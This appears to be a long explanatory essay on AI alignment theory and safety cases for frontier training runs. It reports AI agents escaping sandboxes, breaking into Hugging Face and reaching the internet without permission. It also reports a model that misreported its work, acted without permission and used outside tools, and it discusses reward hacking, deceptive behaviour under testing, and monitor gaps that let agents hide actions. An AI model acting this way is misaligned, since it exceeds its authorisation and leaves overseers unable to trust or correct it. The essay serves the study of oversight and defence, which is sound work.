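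Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proved a regret bound in 2019 without either assumption. Her learner can hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids irreversible mistakes and has some chance of taking the best action. In the button example, the learner would leave the button alone unless the adviser pressed it. The theorem covers finite numbers of models, situations and actions. Someone applying it would also need evidence that the adviser avoids irreversible mistakes, and the adviser's ability to do so is doubtful if people have never faced a similar choice.

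This result is part of a research programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that would let researchers define what it means for an agent to be aligned and then prove that a given algorithm produces an aligned agent.

### When every model is wrong

Regret bounds of this kind usually assume that one of the learner's models describes the true environment exactly. This can't be true of a system in the real world, because its environment includes people and other computers at least as complicated as the system.

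A learner can become very confident in a model even if all the models it considers are wrong. Suppose it considers only two models of a machine, in which the probability of failure on each use is either 1% or 10%. The machine actually works for its first 1,000 uses, then wears out and always fails. After 500 uses without a failure, a learner that started with even odds would favour the 1% model by more than $10^{20}$ to 1, and its confidence would keep growing until the machine wore out.

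Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. In their theory, a model can give a range of probabilities without describing what causes them. The learner chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case its model allows.

For example, a delivery robot can take a long route worth 6 points, or a short one worth 10 points if it is open and nothing if it is blocked. Suppose its model puts the chance that the short route is blocked somewhere between 10% and 30%. In the worst case, 30%, the short route is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, so the robot takes it. It will average at least 7 points without knowing anything about traffic or weather, as long as the chance of a blockage never exceeds 30%.

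This approach can make the robot too cautious. If the range were 10–50%, the worst case would be 5 points, and the robot would take the long route even if the real chance was 10%. Someone also has to know that the range is right, which past data can't fully establish. A range based on the worn-out machine's first 1,000 uses would have excluded what happened next.

Mathematicians also design the algorithms in these theorems to make proofs possible, so the results don't carry over directly to current practice. To apply a regret bound to a Transformer trained by gradient descent, they would have to show that training produces a learner that behaves as the bound requires, and the evidence on inductive bias is far too weak for that.

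### Guaranteeing the safety of a whole system

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches for proving that a complete system is safe in its surroundings. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to a standard at least as strict as the one for critical infrastructure. These approaches have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

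Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a chemical tank, which the specification limits to 100 degrees. In the world model, the temperature changes every minute by the controller's adjustment plus a disturbance of at most 1 degree. The controller adds at most 2 degrees when the tank is at 95 or below, and removes 2 degrees when it is hotter.

A tank at 95 degrees or below can reach at most 95 + 2 + 1 = 98 in one step. A tank between 95 and 98 can reach at most 98 − 2 + 1 = 97. A tank that starts at 95 or below will therefore never exceed 98. The proof only requires the controller to follow two rules, so engineers could let a network far too large to verify choose the adjustments and have a simple program enforce the rules on its output.

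Verifiers can already prove or disprove that small systems are safe. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, which covers control tasks with two to six variables, the verifier must determine whether a system that starts in a safe region always stays there. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving that the system stays in the region in six and disproving it in the other six.

Andrew Dickson and other critics object that a proof can't show that the world model and the specification are right. In the drone benchmark, for example, the two best tools settled all 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a drone stable. But the benchmark's designers had simplified the task by replacing the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs are about that network, and only measurements of real flights can show how closely it matches a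 drone.

The tank has the same problem. Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 minutes without a disturbance above 1 degree. If minutes are independent, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a larger disturbance is below 3 in 10,000 per minute. That still allows up to a 35% chance of at least one in a day. So although the proof is valid, nobody could be certain on this evidence that the tank will stay below 98 degrees.

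Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that they define the guarantee only relative to the world model. Supporters add that an inexact model can be useful if it is conservative enough. For the tank, the argument still works if disturbances can reach 2 degrees, though the limit rises from 98 to 99. At 3 degrees it fails, because two minutes of such disturbances could take the tank from 95 to 100 and then to 101. The engineers therefore only need to show that disturbances never exceed 2 degrees, which is easier than predicting them. They can also monitor the tank and switch to a backup if a disturbance exceeds what the model allows.

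These are good replies for a tank, but they are much less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, because its world model would have to include how people respond to what it tells them. It is hard to see what would serve the purpose of the extra degree, or how a monitor would recognise, before the system did harm, that the world model had failed.

Even if the model is perfect, the specification may be incomplete. A controller that satisfies the temperature limit could let the pressure rise if nobody had specified a pressure limit. A proxy reward can leave things out in the same way, and under strong optimisation both kinds of omission are dangerous. Engineers usually learn what they have left out from accidents and near misses.

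Progress in 2025 and 2026 is clearest in the verifier. In 2026 the competition adopted a new specification language that can express properties involving several networks, or several uses of the same one. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. If AI systems can write good verifiers this quickly, the labour of producing proofs may become a smaller obstacle. That would not answer Dickson's objection, which concerns the proofs' assumptions.

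### Explanations weaker than a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has looked for something less demanding than a proof. Its researchers want to explain a network's behaviour formally, so that a developer can tell when a new input may make the network behave abnormally. An input would be suspicious if the usual explanation no longer accounted for the output, even if the output looked normal.

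One idea behind this work is to assume that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer only when two internal units are both active, and that one is active on 1% of inputs and the other on 2%. The first estimate of how often it gives a dangerous answer is 0.01 × 0.02, or one input in 5,000. If someone then discovers that the second unit is active whenever the first one is, the estimate rises to one in 100. Unlike a proof, such an estimate may need revising, but a researcher can make it without having seen a dangerous answer and improve it as they learn more about the network.

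ARC also chooses which ideas to pursue in an unusual way. Its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down, which lets them reject most algorithms without implementing them. For example, training on human approval might fail because a system learns to make its work look good, as the robot hand did.

ARC acknowledges that this method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Someone working only on paper could have rejected the training that taught a network four-digit addition, because it was plausible that the network would only memorise its examples. A plausible story shows that training might fail, but only an experiment can show how often it does. The method makes more sense if ARC is looking for an algorithm that still works for systems far more capable than any available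 for testing, as it seems to be. ARC expects modern techniques to cause severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Rare failures are a natural test for explanations of this kind. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when ordinary sampling would almost never find an example. They looked at a simple case, the probability that a language model ranks a particular token highest when its inputs come from a known distribution.

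The earlier forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a sample. Wu and Hilton's methods instead use the distribution of inputs and the model's own calculations. One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs likely to produce the target token and then corrects for the oversampling. If an input is ten million times more common in the sample than in normal use, each appearance counts as one ten-millionth. If 10,000 samples produce the token 100 times, all from such inputs, the estimated probability is $10^{-9}$. For the rarest tokens, however, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so the estimate is zero.

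Another of their methods works with the model's activations, the internal values from which it calculates its output. It splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. Ten thousand real activations then yield 100 million artificial ones, enough to contain much rarer events.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the parts are only uncorrelated, which is weaker than being independent. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines the square. In their experiments, this method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

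Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies the survivors, moves the copies at random, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth survive at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is $10^{-8}$. In its ideal form, this procedure gives the right answer on average. But they draw the activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the fit is good in the region where the failures are, which has the least data.

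The tests used Transformers with one, two and four layers, and probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost tied with the older method on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because most of its errors were overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous model might therefore prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate overall.

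For a real product, the developer would first have to describe how users choose their inputs, which nobody can do exactly, and replace the single token with a definition of harmful behaviour. Parulekar and Liu could rank the estimators only because they knew the true probabilities. They note that a developer could not establish such probabilities by ordinary sampling in a realistic deployment.

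## Deciding whether safety work should wait for a theory

No proof yet covers a system like a modern chatbot, but developers build and release such systems. Some researchers think they should stop until there is a science of how the systems work. Others expect that science to develop alongside the systems, or think developers can manage without it if they find and fix failures in time. A lot therefore depends on whether warning signs appear before dangerous failures.

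### The case for theory first

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues for theory in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Early AI researchers tried to work out how thinking works, but he says their successors gave this up because training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data produced powerful systems faster. He thinks that without a science of artificial minds, people have little hope of giving smarter-than-human systems the intended goals.

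Soares expects trained systems to care about things that merely correlated with high scores in training. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting tasty food, with odd preferences such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. The CoinRun agents are a simple case, though the designers could guess the accidental goal by looking at the levels.

His strongest argument is about the first time a system could do irreparable harm. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he will do once he commands the army. A developer who tests an AI system before giving it real power has the same problem. The developer needs a theory of how the system thinks to predict from the test what it will do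 with real power, and that theory can't be fully tested until the system has that power.

Newtonian mechanics is his example of a theory that would fail such a test. For a satellite in low orbit, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in a billion. For a spacecraft at half the speed of light, it gives only 81% of the true value. During centuries of accurate predictions, the only hints of this error were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

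The same argument counts against relying on theory, because a developer would have to trust the theory in conditions where nobody had tested it. Soares accepts this and suggests attempting the smallest task that would serve the purpose, much as a satellite launch stays within the range where Newton's mechanics works.

He also sets a high standard for a science of AI. Researchers would show they understood a network by writing small programs by hand that do part of what it does, and by predicting its strange errors before anyone saw them. Several teams would need this ability, along with competing accounts of how the systems would change as they grew. Regulators could then follow the scientists' consensus when deciding who may build something more capable. Without that consensus, he expects regulators to face many hunches and promises and be unable to tell which are sound.

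Soares would rather stop AI development and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers, than have theorists hurry while development continues. He expects better understanding to make systems more powerful before it makes them safer, because anyone who figures out how a network works can also see what it does badly. His fallback is to make AI a science again, but only if something prevents that science from causing a disaster first.

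The record of deep learning theory somewhat supports his view. Its clearest practical product, muP, helps laboratories train large models. A participant in the discussion of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* says that muP by itself has almost no relevance to safety. But some safety research doesn't seem to add much capability. For example, an inoculation prompt, where it works, changes what a model learns from cheating without obviously making it a better programmer.

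### Whether dangerous failures give warning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was more hopeful about trial and error. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, he guessed that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further efforts by those who focus on the long-term future. He called this estimate extremely rough. His main reason was that AI will probably develop gradually enough for people to correct problems as they go, and that researchers will correct them.

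On this view, smaller failures with the same underlying cause will come before any failure bad enough to cause extinction, and people will notice them, understand them and remove the cause. The argument is meant to cover deception too. A system that works against its developers must at some point have learned that this works to its advantage, and its early attempts may be clumsy enough to catch.

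This could go wrong in several ways. A proxy reward may work well for a weak system and fail only when a stronger one finds ways around it. Some behaviour may begin only when a system understands that it is in training, so it can't be observed before then. Abilities also develop unevenly, so people might underestimate a system that plans very well because it still can't hold a conversation. Developers may also correct the behaviour they see without removing its cause.

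A rough calculation shows how reliable the process has to be. Suppose there are ten independent flaws, any of which would eventually be catastrophic if left unrepaired. Each has a 95% chance of giving a visible warning, and developers then have a 95% chance of repairing it properly. The chance that they repair all ten is about 36%. If both probabilities are 99%, it rises to 82%. But if all ten failures have a single cause, one good repair fixes them all, and the chance of that is 90% even with the lower figures.

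So far, it has been easier to get early warning of failures than to fix them. Reward hacking appeared in harmless settings such as the boat-racing game long before today's models existed, yet reasoning models were still exploiting flaws in their tasks in 2025. A fix can also hide a failure without removing it, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

Someone who thinks warnings are likely might still want stronger evidence of safety before going ahead. Switching a system on requires a strong argument that it is safe, while a rough argument that it could be disastrous is enough to leave it off. Shah's guess leaves about a 10% chance of extinction, a far higher risk than anyone would accept from a bridge. But this is an argument about how much risk to take, and it is weaker if other developers will go ahead on less evidence. In that case, making their systems somewhat safer may be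 more useful than a proof that comes too late to affect them.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning is already emerging, and give five kinds of evidence. Researchers have solved some simple networks exactly. They have also found limits, such as infinite width, that make other networks easier to analyse. Simple empirical laws describe the loss and sharpness of real networks. Theorists can explain what some hyperparameters do. Finally, networks with different designs often learn similar things.

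For this last point, they cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite evidence that as language models improve, they represent their inputs more like vision models do. However, a 2026 study found that such convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If networks are alike, a theory tested on one should apply to others. But they could be alike in most respects and differ in the one that matters for safety. The 100 BERT models had similar scores on ordinary sentences but differed widely on the example of the doctor and the lawyer.

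Simon and colleagues argue that the theory would help safety because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also want it to support mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks work internally. Researchers in that field often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology.

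They list ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws and explaining why some optimisers work better than others. None of the ten is about predicting a model's goals.

*Quick Paper Review* (2026), by the blogger who later changed their mind about infinite-width theory, finds a stronger case that the theory exists than that it is useful. It argues that the field has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers who train language models have not found it useful. The more serious objection for safety is that learning mechanics isn't meant to reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned. Nobody could use it to audit a network, because knowing how similar training runs turn out on average doesn't show whether a particular run is an exception.

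Simon and colleagues could accept this, since they present the theory as a foundation for other kinds of study and say its goal should not be to describe everything. In a later post, the blogger gives the field more credit because the work leading to muP built up over years and produced predictions that experiments confirmed. Neither point means the theory can be used to inspect a single model.

A commenter on the review instead took the lack of applications as a sign that the missing part is probably a theory of data. Theorists now have sophisticated accounts of how networks learn, but they have had great trouble connecting these to the best language models. Physicists can describe any gas with a few general laws, but whether a piece of metal will crack can depend on the details of that piece. A language model's abilities may likewise depend on details of its data. Writing Ruby code is obviously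 more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how a theorist could work that out from the loss functions of the three tasks.

The reviewer replied that theorists had plenty of elaborate mathematics in 2016 too, and that it was even less relevant to practice. What a system learns depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock can't learn from any dataset. If a theory of learning has had little practical use, there is no obvious reason to expect more from a theory of data. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary and include a theory of data in their project.

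### Singular learning theory as a theory for alignment

Hoogland (2025) also treats data as central in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Hoogland had argued in an earlier series of posts, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and aims, and that a useful replacement would probably build on singular learning theory.

The talk and *You Are What You Eat*, which the speaker co-wrote, both stress that developers make models safe mainly by changing the data or feedback, using the same training methods that give a model its abilities. In practice, alignment then means choosing the right data, so developers need to be able to predict how a change in the data will affect the model.

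Hoogland and his colleagues calculate the effect of a small change in the data. Let $\phi$ be some property of the model, such as how easily users can talk it into breaking its rules, and let $h$ be the size of the change, such as a slightly larger share of computer code. Then

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h \approx \langle\phi\rangle_0 + \chi h$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over parameter settings and $\chi$, the susceptibility, is the rate at which the average starts to change. Hoogland believes that a version of this method predicts the results of retraining on altered data as well as any other.

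For larger changes, he suggests adding further terms to the formula, as physicists do, and hopes that a few will be enough. This may fail for the changes that matter most, because singular learning theory itself predicts abrupt switches between solutions. Suppose a Bayesian learner favours the intended solution over a shortcut by 20 units of free energy, which gives the shortcut a probability of about two in a billion. If a change in the data shifts the balance by 40 units towards the shortcut, the shortcut becomes almost certain. But its probability at first rises by only about two in a billion per unit, so a straight-line forecast puts it below one in ten million, even after the full shift. Adding terms doesn't help, because the series doesn't converge for a change this large.

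Hoogland acknowledges that he models training as Bayesian learning and then checks whether the predictions hold for real networks. In the discussion of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory expected Bayesian probabilities to govern the paths of gradient descent to a significant degree, but said that this work remained to be done. A critic doubted that the theory's main terms are the largest ones for networks with many more parameters than they need. Even so, this approach is closer than learning mechanics to what an auditor wants, because researchers can measure susceptibilities on an individual model.

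### Learning from experiments on real models

Anthropic defended a mainly experimental approach in a 2023 statement of its views on safety. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without strong models could end up studying the wrong problems. It also expected safety methods to be hard to plan in advance and to require repeated trial and revision. It accepted that making very capable AI safe might be impossible, and said its task would then be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm.

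The accidental discovery of emergent misalignment supports this approach, because a group with only GPT-4o mini, not the larger GPT-4o, could easily have missed it.

But somebody has to build powerful models before anyone can experiment on them. If understanding a model also helps people build a stronger one, as Soares expects, a laboratory that builds models to study them adds to the danger. The laboratory can answer that its competitors would build them anyway, but this defence is weaker if its own progress speeds those competitors up.

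If no adequate theory exists, experiment would be the only option. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* expresses a strong suspicion that there is no full theory of deep learning, and compares training a network to teaching a student a skill. If that is right, safety work that waited for a full theory would never start. But a developer may not need a full theory. The analysis of the edge of stability answers a narrow question about training without explaining what the network learns, and a similarly narrow theory of when deception survives safety training would be very useful.

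### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Simon and colleagues cite steam engines and aeroplanes, as LeCun did in the alchemy dispute, but they stress that the theory eventually followed and that aerodynamics then led to better aircraft.

Hoogland tells the history of steam power as a story about safety. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded in Norwich, England, killing ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. Hoogland compares these measures to more interpretable AI designs, guardrails, and tests for dangerous abilities. He thinks AI now needs the kind of deeper understanding that thermodynamics later brought to steam power.

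Thermodynamics probably deserves less credit for safe boilers than this suggests. The committee made its recommendations before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Physicists knew the main laws by the 1850s, but in 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* still exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat. Whether a boiler bursts also depends on the metal, the quality of repairs and the water level, which engineers learned to control through standards and inspection. A theory of average loss could be just as successful and still not cover the part of an AI system that fails.

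People on both sides of the argument cite the Wright brothers. One side says that rivals added engines and crashed while the brothers first worked out how to steer, so AI developers should solve control before they add power. A commenter on Soares's post objects that nearly the opposite happened. The brothers worked on making better gliders, found that much of the published data was wrong, and collected their own. They solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to learn on. This was possible because they could usually survive a mistake in a glider.

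A careful test can mislead, as it did with a later aircraft, the Comet, which was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight because of metal fatigue, killing everyone on board. The makers had put a section of cabin through many more pressure cycles than either aircraft had flown. But they had previously tested the same section at a much higher pressure, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue. Investigators found the cause by studying the wreckage and by repeatedly pressurising a whole Comet in a tank of water until it failed.

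Engineers could learn from the *Sultana* and the Comets because most of the world was unharmed and people could change the next design. If an AI system took lasting control, nobody would be able to do that. The comparison is also too optimistic because an AI system might behave better during an inspection, which a boiler can't do, and because copies of one AI model share its flaws. A situation that makes one copy fail could therefore make all of them fail, whereas boilers built separately are unlikely to fail together.

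### The facts in dispute

Researchers could investigate some of this disagreement empirically. Shah's argument depends on whether severe failures have the same causes as mild ones. Developers could record the cause of each serious failure they find and check whether an earlier, weaker model had already shown it. If weaker models usually had, that would be encouraging, but the record could not cover abilities that no system has yet had.

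Researchers could also examine whether understanding networks helps capability more than safety by tracing how laboratories later used each discovery. muP and inoculation prompts suggest different answers, and two examples are far too few to settle the question. If Soares is right, funding more theory without restraining development could make things worse.

Whether waiting is practical also depends on when the theory would arrive. Simon and colleagues' estimate of a decade applies to questions about training in general, and nobody has given a comparable estimate for a theory that could establish what a particular model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Unless such a theory arrives before very capable systems do, waiting for it would require every leading developer to stop, including those who think they can fix failures as they appear.

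Whether developers can repair a failure so that it doesn't return is the easiest of these questions to test now. One team could repair a known failure in a model, and a second team that had no part in the repair could try to bring the failure back by changing the prompts, the setting or the later training. The results on sleeper agents and conditional misalignment suggest that many current repairs would fail this test, which is a problem for developers who rely on learning from small failures, because they need repairs that last.

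## Making the case that a training run is safe enough to continue

Developers who go ahead without a full theory still have to decide, for each run, whether to continue training. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power justify similar decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In September 2026, after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI proposed that developers should prepare something similar before continuing any reinforcement learning run that trains their most capable, or frontier, models.

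### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objective is the claim the developer wants to establish, for example that a model will rarely do anything its user has not authorised. The scope is the model, tools and uses the claim covers. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and always depends on assumptions. If the evidence is 10,000 tests without a failure, one assumption is that real tasks resemble the tests.

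A case should also list the observations that would make the developer withdraw it. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers start work on a safety case at the beginning of development and continue until they retire the system. A case for a training run could therefore stop being valid partway through, for instance if the model gains an ability that the tests did not cover.

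Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, doubts that these methods carry over easily to advanced AI. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then specify the conditions of use, usually considering harm from intended use rather than from an adversary. This approach suits a training run poorly, because the model itself can be an adversary inside the boundary if it looks for gaps in its restrictions.

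Definitions of a safety case have mostly been about deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic was already considering training too when it published sketches of possible arguments in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. It estimated that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

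### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* starts from practices rather than a limit on risk. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational rules and the investigation of incidents. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

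The technical evidence begins with the reward. Developers should check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders (the programs or models that assign the reward) to penalise attempts to exploit them. They should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate at which the run must stop. Graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because rewarding that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

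Developers should also assume that some of this will fail. They should look for gaps in the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works, by having checkpoints from the run attack it. A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Records of what the agents did should be impossible to alter.

The blogger thezvi summarises the operational rules in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff would write down their objections before a run, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. The company would need to be able to pause it or return to an earlier checkpoint, and would have to describe the remaining risks.

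The post calls full adoption a big improvement but questions whether it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One concern is that the approach relies on listing risks, and a list can't include a failure nobody has thought of. The post also recommends counting an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would give developers much more data. If a model makes 100 attempts to escape a sandbox and the sandbox stops 99, a company that records only escapes will count one incident instead of 100.

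### What the 2026 incidents revealed

OpenAI had foreseen that a model could be dangerous during development, but the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards at that stage too late. They were required only for models at the highest capability level, called Critical. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

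The company had also misjudged what to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

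Other failures appeared when employees used a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

In September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new restrictions. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the restrictions, and they found previously unknown flaws. This test was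 useful, but earlier runs had relied on the same flawed restrictions.

Monitoring worked better than containment in September. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the expanded monitoring system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and, in a replay of the July incident, raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence than the September result because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to the July incident and already knew what that incident looked like.

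Internal tests did catch the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI shelved the release. The same post by thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

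These tests worked as a check on release. But the results came after training had produced the model, so they are weaker evidence that developers can tell during a run how it will turn out. One success also isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many comparable problems the same tests have missed.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A lawsuit by the state of California alleges 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them.

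### A case for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to continue a run that is training a coding agent. The developer claims that the finished model will exceed its authorisation in fewer than one in 1,000 of the company's own coding tasks, and that no unauthorised action during the run will affect an outside system. The scope is a fixed set of tools, with no use by customers. The argument could have six steps:

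| Step | Evidence | Assumption | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rarely rewards unauthorised actions | Test: audit of rewarded attempts | Reviewers recognise a violation | A stronger model finds subtler ones |
| The rate of violations will stay low | Fitted law: trend across checkpoints | The trend continues | Later training reverses it |
| The tests can expose a hidden tendency | Deliberate experiment: copies trained to have one | Planted tendencies resemble natural ones | A natural one needs a cue nobody tried |
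| The finished model rarely exceeds its authorisation | Test: fresh tasks | The tasks resemble real work | Real tasks are longer, or the model recognises the tests |
| Staff will stop a violation in time | Measurement during training: live monitoring | The monitor covers every action | Some activity goes unmonitored |
| A violation cannot reach outside systems | Theorem: proof about an access filter | The real software matches the proof's model | The software has an unknown flaw |

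Suppose the audit's reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen attempts that earned a reward and find no violations. By the 3/*n* rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 rewarded attempts involved a violation. If the run rewards ten million attempts, up to 10,000 of them could have taught the model to exceed its authorisation. Nobody can predict from theory whether that many would make it a habit. The result applies only to the model that produced those attempts, so the developer has to repeat the audit as the model improves.

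Extrapolating the trend is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose the rate of violations is 0.8% after 1,000 training steps, 0.4% after 2,000 and 0.2% after 4,000. If it keeps halving with every doubling, it will be 0.05% after 16,000 steps, well within the claimed limit. But at a rate of 0.2%, testing a checkpoint on 10,000 tasks gives about 20 violations, and chance alone could produce anything from 12 to 29. More importantly, no theory implies that the rate must keep falling, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on this kind of behaviour.

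Developers can use model organisms to estimate how much a clean test result should reassure them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes 60 copies of a checkpoint to exceed their authorisation and conceal it, and the tests expose all 60. By the same rule, the tests miss fewer than 5% of such models. If the developer initially saw a 10% chance that the real model had a similar hidden tendency, a clean result would lower that to about 0.6%, assuming a 5% miss rate. But if natural tendencies are harder to find and the tests miss half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%. The conditional misalignment experiments are a reason to take the second figure seriously, because the behaviour they found depended on cues that the standard questions lacked.

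Fresh tasks give direct evidence about the finished model, but their length matters. Suppose the model has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding its authorisation at each action. It would then do so in about one in 2,000 test tasks of 50 actions, which satisfies the claim, but in about one in 20 real tasks of 5,000 actions. OpenAI similarly attributed the failures of its long-running model to its persistence, which gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. The developer therefore has to test the model on tasks as long as the real ones, or limit the claim to short tasks.

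In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the system uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could have about an hour to act. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but people or software still have to decide to give that order.

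Outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

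The proof could cover a small program that blocks every network request not on an approved list. As with the temperature controller, engineers can verify such a program without understanding the model. This step is attractive because it is the only one that could hold for every possible model. However, the model might bypass the filter through other software, and the flaws that OpenAI's agents discovered before October were in systems that people had believed were secure.

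The developer should also fix the conditions for stopping before the run continues. For this claim, they could include:

- any unauthorised action that reaches an outside system
- a rewarded violation in a later audit
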